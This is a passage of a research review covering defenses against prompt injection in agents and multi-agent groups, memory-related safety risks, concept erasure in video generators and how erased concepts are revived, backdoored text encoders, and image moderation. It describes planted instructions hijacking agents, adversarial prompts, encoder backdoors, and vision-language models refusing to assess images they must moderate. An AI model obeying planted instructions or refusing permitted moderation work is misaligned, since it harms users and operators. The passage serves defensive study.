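Both groups report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless input. Liang and colleagues' detector averaged 0.97 to 0.98 over six attacks on each of three models. In a preliminary experiment, Hua and colleagues reached 0.99 with a simple distance measure on one middle layer of LLaVA, ahead of JailDAM (0.96), GradSafe (0.85) and HiddenDetect (0.81). The harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the training inputs, which makes the task much easier than real use. AUROC also averages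 over all thresholds, whereas a deployed detector needs a very low false positive rate, so these scores are not enough to tell whether either method beats JDJN.

### Planning before reading

An ordinary agent picks each tool call after reading the result of the last one, so an instruction hidden in a result can lead it to make a new call. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the agent plan its calls before it reads any untrusted data. The plan is a graph in which each node is a tool call and each arrow shows that one call needs the result of another. The agent works through the graph in order.

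In one of their examples, a user going to Tokyo asks an agent for the address, rating and lowest price of a hotel called City Hub. If the rating is above 4 and the price below 200, the agent should also add a calendar reminder to book it. The agent plans three lookups and one calendar entry, leaving the entry's location as "unknown". It then finds a rating of 4.3, a lowest price of 100 and the address, which it fills in as the location. One of the hotel's reviews contains a planted instruction to reserve a different hotel. The agent reads it but doesn't reserve that hotel, because the plan includes no booking.

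In many tasks, an agent cannot foresee everything it will need to read. For example, an agent asked to find the channel where Alice mentioned a coffee mug cannot know in advance which channels exist. IPIGuard therefore separates tools that only read information from tools that change something, and lets the agent add calls to the read-only tools as it works.

An attack is harder to block when the user's task and the planted instruction need the same tool. A plan to pay a bill, for example, has to include a payment, and an attacker could try to change the recipient. IPIGuard prompts the agent to write any instruction it finds in the data as a separate tool call. The system never runs that call but reports to the agent that it succeeded, and the agent goes back to filling in the payment the user wanted.

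An and colleagues tested IPIGuard on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, Slack, travel and banking. It has 629 test cases, each combining a task with an injection. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini against the strongest of four standard attacks.

| Defense | Injections that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 50% | 7 s |
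| Spotlight (marks outside data and tells the model to ignore instructions in it) | 22% | 54% | 8 s |
| Sandwich (repeats the user's request after each tool call) | 9% | 51% | 66 s |
| Detector (stops the task if a classifier finds an injection) | 9% | 23% | 23 s |
| Tool Filter (picks a subset of tools in advance) | 5% | 55% | 6 s |
| IPIGuard | 0.6% | 57% | 14 s |

The 0.6% is four cases out of 629. Without attacks, the agent completed 67% of tasks with IPIGuard and 68% with no defense, a difference of one task. IPIGuard's main running cost is that it uses more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for). Tool Filter provides much of the benefit and costs less than running the agent with no defense, which suggests that restricting tools matters more than how they are restricted.

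IPIGuard reduces the agent's flexibility more than the overall score shows. It restricts tasks in which the user tells the agent to act on what it reads, such as checking a to-do list and paying the bills on it. In the office tasks, where such requests are more common, the agent completed 68% under attack with IPIGuard and 75% without it, averaged over the four attacks. An and colleagues argue that users should avoid such requests, because an agent allowed to follow outside instructions cannot easily tell good ones from bad. They are right about the danger, but handling a to-do list is one of the main things people want an agent for.

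IPIGuard also does not cover injections that change only the agent's answer, like the planted review in the library example, because the agent can obey them without using an extra tool. An and colleagues consider such attacks a limited practical risk, but they seem to underestimate the risk for an agent that gives advice. They also assume that reading is harmless, which is doubtful because a request for a web page can send private information to whoever runs the site.

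Still, IPIGuard is a stronger kind of defense than a detector like JDJN, which has to recognize each attack. IPIGuard blocks an unplanned payment no matter how convincing the injection was.

### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, so a single hijacked agent can mislead the rest. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this risk with 1,356 cases, each pairing one of 28 attacks with a task in math, coding, science or medicine. The attacks are designed to hijack the group into doing something else, disrupt its work or make it leak private information. The tests cover six popular multi-agent systems, with one malicious agent at a time.

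Defenses that work in simple settings often failed here. The table gives results for coding tasks on MetaGPT, a system whose agents fill different roles on a software team.

| Defense | Tasks solved without attack | Hijacking succeeded | Disruption succeeded | Leak succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 79% | 80% | 60% |
| Detector | 26% | 91% | 87% | 61% |
| Delimiter (same idea as Spotlight) | 19% | 67% | 82% | 60% |
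| Sandwich | 51% | 10% | 0% | 72% |
| AGrail | 7% | 12% | 97% | 20% |
| G-Safeguard | 31% | 46% | 93% | 43% |
| ACI-Sentinel | 44% | 0% | 7% | 10% |

Sandwich nearly eliminated two kinds of attack but made data leaks more common. An and colleagues explain that a request for private data is usually part of the legitimate task, so repeating the task, as Sandwich does, reinforces the request. G-Safeguard, which removes suspicious agents, was developed in a simplified setting where all agents have the same role and vote on the answer. In MetaGPT, each agent has its own job, so removing one can disrupt the work. AGrail blocked most hijacking but left the group able to do almost nothing.

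A low attack success rate can also be misleading when a system has no defense. Attacks hijacked CAMEL, another of the six systems, in only 20% of coding cases when it ran on GPT-4o-mini, while they hijacked MetaGPT every time. But CAMEL solved just 14% of the coding tasks without an attack, and An and colleagues conclude that the same weakness often kept it from carrying out the attacker's instructions.

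An and colleagues' own defense, ACI-Sentinel, cuts an agent's working information down to what the task needs after each step, without trying to decide which messages are suspicious. It did best overall on MetaGPT, but on AgentVerse it raised the success rate of disruption from 60% to 74%, so it needs testing on any new system before adoption. The experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a small Qwen model, all old by the time the paper appeared. They did not include a planning defense like IPIGuard, an approach that An and colleagues suggest extending to groups of agents.

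### Agents that remember their users

An agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. For example, a user might mention in passing that peanuts once put them in the hospital, then ask for a satay recipe weeks later. The usual recipe would be dangerous for this user, though safe for most people. *PerMemSafe* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents with long-term memory notice such risks, which emerge gradually over long conversations. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether an agent resists attacks from whether what it remembers is still appropriate for a particular user and purpose.

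The best existing agent was safe only about half the time. SentinelMem, a memory framework from the same team, infers risks to the user and updates them as the conversation goes on. It improved safety by 23.8% over earlier memory frameworks without making the agent less helpful. Starting from a 50% safety rate, that would mean about 62% if the gain is relative, or 74% if it is in percentage points.

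Giving agents more memory can also weaken their refusals. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found that agents with harmless memories of their users complied with harmful requests more often than agents with no memory, in most categories of harm. The effect was largest for systems that store detailed episodes and smallest for Mem0, which keeps more abstract memories. But an abstract memory that omits a user's peanut allergy would not protect that user when they ask for satay.

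## Safety of image and video generators

Developers can usually stop an image or video generator from showing a chosen subject when someone asks for it directly. Stopping people who look for a way around the block is harder, and a model that no longer shows a subject may still be able to generate it. The lab's main work in this area is VideoEraser, which steers a video away from an unwanted subject as the generator makes it.

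### From prompt to picture

Most of these generators are diffusion models. A text encoder first turns the prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each word or part of a word. The generator then starts from random noise and removes it over 25 to 50 steps, guided by the embeddings. A video generator does this for many frames together and has extra parts that keep the motion smooth.

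Concept erasure stops a generator from producing a chosen subject even when asked for it. Suppose the library adds a tool that makes short video trailers for novels, and it doesn't want the trailers to show real celebrities. As with the chatbot, it could filter prompts, but the filter would miss a description that doesn't name the celebrity. It could also filter outputs, but only after paying to generate each video. Concept erasure instead changes the generation process so that the celebrity's face never forms.

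### How VideoEraser steers a video

*VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method of concept erasure that needs only the name of the unwanted concept.

VideoEraser's first stage changes the prompt's embeddings. In the prompt "a street in the style of Van Gogh", for example, the unwanted concept might be "Van Gogh". VideoEraser averages the embeddings of the whole prompt, then leaves out one word at a time and averages the rest. It splits each average into a part that points in the direction of "Van Gogh" and a part that doesn't. If leaving out a word makes the second part at least 1% larger, VideoEraser treats that word as a trigger. It removes the Van Gogh component from the trigger's embedding and aligns what remains with the whole prompt's average embedding. That average still includes the trigger word, so some of the unwanted meaning may remain. The other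 words' embeddings don't change.

The second stage guides the removal of noise. At each step, a generator normally estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. VideoEraser adds a third estimate, with the unwanted concept as the prompt, and combines them as

*ε* = *ε*₀ + *w* × [(*ε*ₚ − *ε*₀) − *μ* × (*ε*ₑ − *ε*₀)].

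Here *ε*₀ is the estimate without a prompt, *ε*ₚ the estimate with the adjusted prompt and *ε*ₑ the estimate with the unwanted concept. The number *w* sets how closely the video follows the prompt, and *μ* sets how strongly VideoEraser pushes away from the concept. If *ε*ₚ and *ε*ₑ are far apart, the prompt is probably unrelated to the concept and *μ* is zero. Otherwise *μ* grows from step to step, because early steps determine the overall layout and a strong push there would spoil it. All frames get the same *μ*, which helps prevent flicker.

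Below the cutoff, *μ* is proportional to the gap between *ε*ₚ and *ε*ₑ, so the push is, oddly, weakest when the prompt matches the unwanted concept most closely. A large constant multiplies the gap, so this should matter only for near-perfect matches.

Both stages use what the model has already learned about the concept, so they don't require retraining it or collecting pictures of the subject. Blocking another subject requires only its name, whereas methods that retrain the model may need a separate copy of the model for each subject.

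### Results on four tasks

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on AnimateDiff, an open video generator built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. They compared VideoEraser's scores, where lower is better, with those of SAFREE, an earlier method that works mainly on the prompt's embeddings, and negative prompts, a common setting that tells a generator what to avoid.

| What they erased | What the score measures | No erasure | SAFREE | Negative prompt | VideoEraser |
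|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten objects | An image classifier's average confidence that the object is there | 77% | 45% | 11% | 3% |
| Five artists' styles | How often GPT-4o picks that artist | 93% | 69% | 70% | 55% |
| Five celebrities | How often a face detector's first guess is that person | 60% | 52% | 11% | 5% |
| Five kinds of explicit content | GPT-4o's average rating of how unsafe the video is | 73% | 49% | 69% | 38% |

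The main claim is an average reduction of 46% compared with the baselines, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on which baseline is used. Averaged over the four tasks, the scores in the table are 56% lower than SAFREE's, 47% lower than those of negative prompts, and 41% lower than those of the better baseline for each task.

VideoEraser works well on things with a definite appearance and much less well on broad ideas, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Among the kinds of explicit content, it cut the score for pornography from 90% to 29%, but the score for terrorism only from 51% to 44%. The style result probably understates how well VideoEraser removes styles, because GPT-4o had to choose one of five artists and could not answer "none of these". Even a video with no trace of Van Gogh would sometimes count as his. For artists whose style is hard to erase, it may be more practical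 to check afterwards whether a generator has copied them, which is the subject of *ArtistAuditor* (2025), another paper on NESA Lab's list.

Erasing one subject also damages others. Erasing one object lowered the average score for the other nine from 72% to 60%, and erasing one celebrity lowered the detector's recognition rate for the others from 63% to 48%. Competing methods mostly did more damage. The balance between erasing one subject and preserving others also depends on the 1% threshold for trigger words. In a test that erased garbage trucks, lowering the threshold to 0.1% cut the score for other objects from 59% to 18%.

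VideoEraser changed picture quality little. The largest drop was in object erasure, where an automatic rating of how attractive the videos looked fell from 88 to 83. Generation took 35% to 50% longer because of the third noise estimate, though Xu and colleagues say computing the estimates in parallel would remove the delay. VideoEraser also worked on four other video generators, including CogVideoX, but the published scores for these cover only chain saws and French horns.

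To see whether users could get around the erasure, the team ran seven existing sets of adversarial prompts that other researchers had written to make generators produce nudity. The prompts succeeded 56–96% of the time on plain AnimateDiff, 40–66% with SAFREE and 11–39% with VideoEraser. This is a clear improvement, but a service that must block nudity could not rely on VideoEraser alone. A determined attacker would probably do better, because nobody had adapted these prompts to VideoEraser.

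Later work on video criticizes such methods. In *CleanVideo*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules cannot follow a subject as it forms in different places and frames, so they either miss it or damage the rest of the picture. This only partly applies to VideoEraser, which adjusts its push from step to step but cannot push harder on one frame or one part of the picture than on another. CleanVideo can, though its extra components must be trained. Liao and colleagues report better results than four earlier methods, including VideoEraser. *EraseSAE* (2026) goes further and finds that no existing video method erases a subject precisely without lowering overall quality.

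An operator can also misuse erasure. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026), which presents another erasure method for video, warns that erasure could suppress harmless or socially important content and recommends that operators disclose which concepts they restrict.

### Whether erased concepts stay erased

VideoEraser leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without it can still generate the unwanted subject. CleanVideo has the same limitation, and Liao and colleagues claim protection only while the whole system stays intact. This limitation is acceptable for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, but the defenses offer no protection once people can download the model.

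Other methods try to remove a concept by editing the model's weights. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested six of them on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They first confirmed that each edited model no longer produced the concept. They then compared its internal activations with those of the original model and picked a few dozen features that had responded to the concept before the edit. During generation, they added the original model's signal for those features, without changing the prompts or weights. The table shows how often a detector then found the concept in pictures of new scenes.

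| Concept | Original model | Edited models with the added signal, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 100% | 81–100% |
| Cat | 100% | 10–81% |
| Nudity | 91% | 48–77% |
| Seurat's style | 84% | 55–94% |
| Stormtrooper | 100% | 31–78% |
| Pikachu | 100% | 0–25% |
| Van Gogh's style | 68% | 0–15% |
| Monet's style | 47% | 0% |

When the team used random features instead, the detector found the concept less than 15% of the time in all but one case, so the effect depends on the right features. But Shi and colleagues point out that the added signal, which came from the original model, may have supplied the concept instead of reviving something left in the edited model. Some pictures also had only the concept's texture or parts. The published rates are somewhat inflated because the team ran two versions of the test and reported the stronger result for each combination.

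A low rate does not prove that the concept is gone. The highest rate at which Van Gogh's style came back was 15%, with an erasure method called UCE. In a different test of UCE, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) found that the style returned when the original model ran the first 5 of 50 steps of a picture and the edited model finished it.

These are tests for developers more than realistic attacks, because anyone who has the original model can use that instead. They matter most to a developer who wants to release an edited model and claim that it cannot produce nudity. To support that claim, the developer needs evidence from several kinds of test, beyond a set of prompts that no longer work.

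### Backdoors in downloaded text encoders

People who build image generators often download a ready-made text encoder from a sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. In *TWIST*, Xindi Li and colleagues, including Ji, found that such an encoder can carry a backdoor. The backdoor worked 91% of the time on average across the triggers they tried, and planting it took 25 seconds and no training data.

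A backdoored text encoder poses a danger similar to that of a backdoored language model, but it is smaller and easier to overlook. A prompt filter may miss the trigger, which can be an ordinary word. VideoEraser might not help either, since it relies on the same encoder to identify words that evoke the unwanted concept, though nobody seems to have tested this. Image and video generators often use the same text encoders, so one backdoored encoder could affect both.

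The same precautions apply as for a downloaded language model. Users can compare the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. This reveals tampering after publication but not a backdoor the developer put there. An output filter adds some protection because it checks the picture itself, but it would miss a backdoor whose pictures break no rule, such as one that swaps one company's logo for another's.

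### Filters that check the picture

Ji's work on image filters includes *VModA* (Bao, Wang et al., 2025), which checks pictures against a rule written in plain words. It uses written rules because rules differ between countries and platforms, and a classifier trained on one definition of violence cannot easily switch to another. Ji is eighth of the nine authors.

VModA sharpens the picture, reads any text in it and uses a vision-language model to check whether the whole picture breaks the rule. It then enlarges individual regions and repeats the check, since small details can be easy to miss. If it finds no violation, the model describes the objects, then what is happening, then any symbolism or hidden meaning, and VModA checks each description against the rule. Finally, a language model checks all the text together. VModA flags the picture if it finds a violation at any point.

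Safety training interferes with moderation because some vision-language models refuse to assess the images they are supposed to moderate. When asked directly about pornography, the open model MiniCPM-V was right only 49% of the time, and refusals caused 77% of its errors. VModA therefore collects ten answers and uses a language model to combine them, ignoring the refusals. Together with VModA's other steps, this raised MiniCPM-V's accuracy to 96%.

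The published figures imply that, in a test on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 ordinary pictures, VModA with MiniCPM-V caught 99.7% of the pornographic ones and wrongly flagged about 7% of the ordinary ones. Microsoft's commercial filter caught 96.9%, with about the same false positive rate. VModA therefore has a small lead at detecting pornography, the task that commercial filters handle best.

The headline gain of 54.3 points comes from pictures of school bullying, where VModA with GPT-4o scored 95% and the best commercial filter scored 41%. This comparison is less fair because VModA had a rule written for bullying, while the commercial filters checked for violence in general. When Bao and colleagues gave VModA a general rule about violence, its score fell to 68%. In addition, all 300 pictures showed bullying, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

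Flagging a picture after any single violation helps catch subtle cases but also increases false alarms. If six independent checks each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless pictures, together they would flag about 6%. VModA flagged between 8% and 30% of protest photos with a violence score of zero, depending on the model behind it, while the commercial filters flagged at most 4%. Some of those photos contained racist symbols or aggressive text, which the original labels did not account for. Wrong labels also affected other tests. A manual check of 82 pictures that were labeled pornographic but that VModA had passed as normal found that 62 were not pornographic.

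Bao and colleagues tested VModA on photos, video frames and memes, mostly from the web, so a company that wants to use it to screen an image generator's output should first test it on pictures from that generator. VModA is slow because it may query a model dozens of times per picture, and the models it relies on can themselves be jailbroken. It therefore makes more sense as a second check on uncertain cases, or for rules that a faster filter was not trained on.
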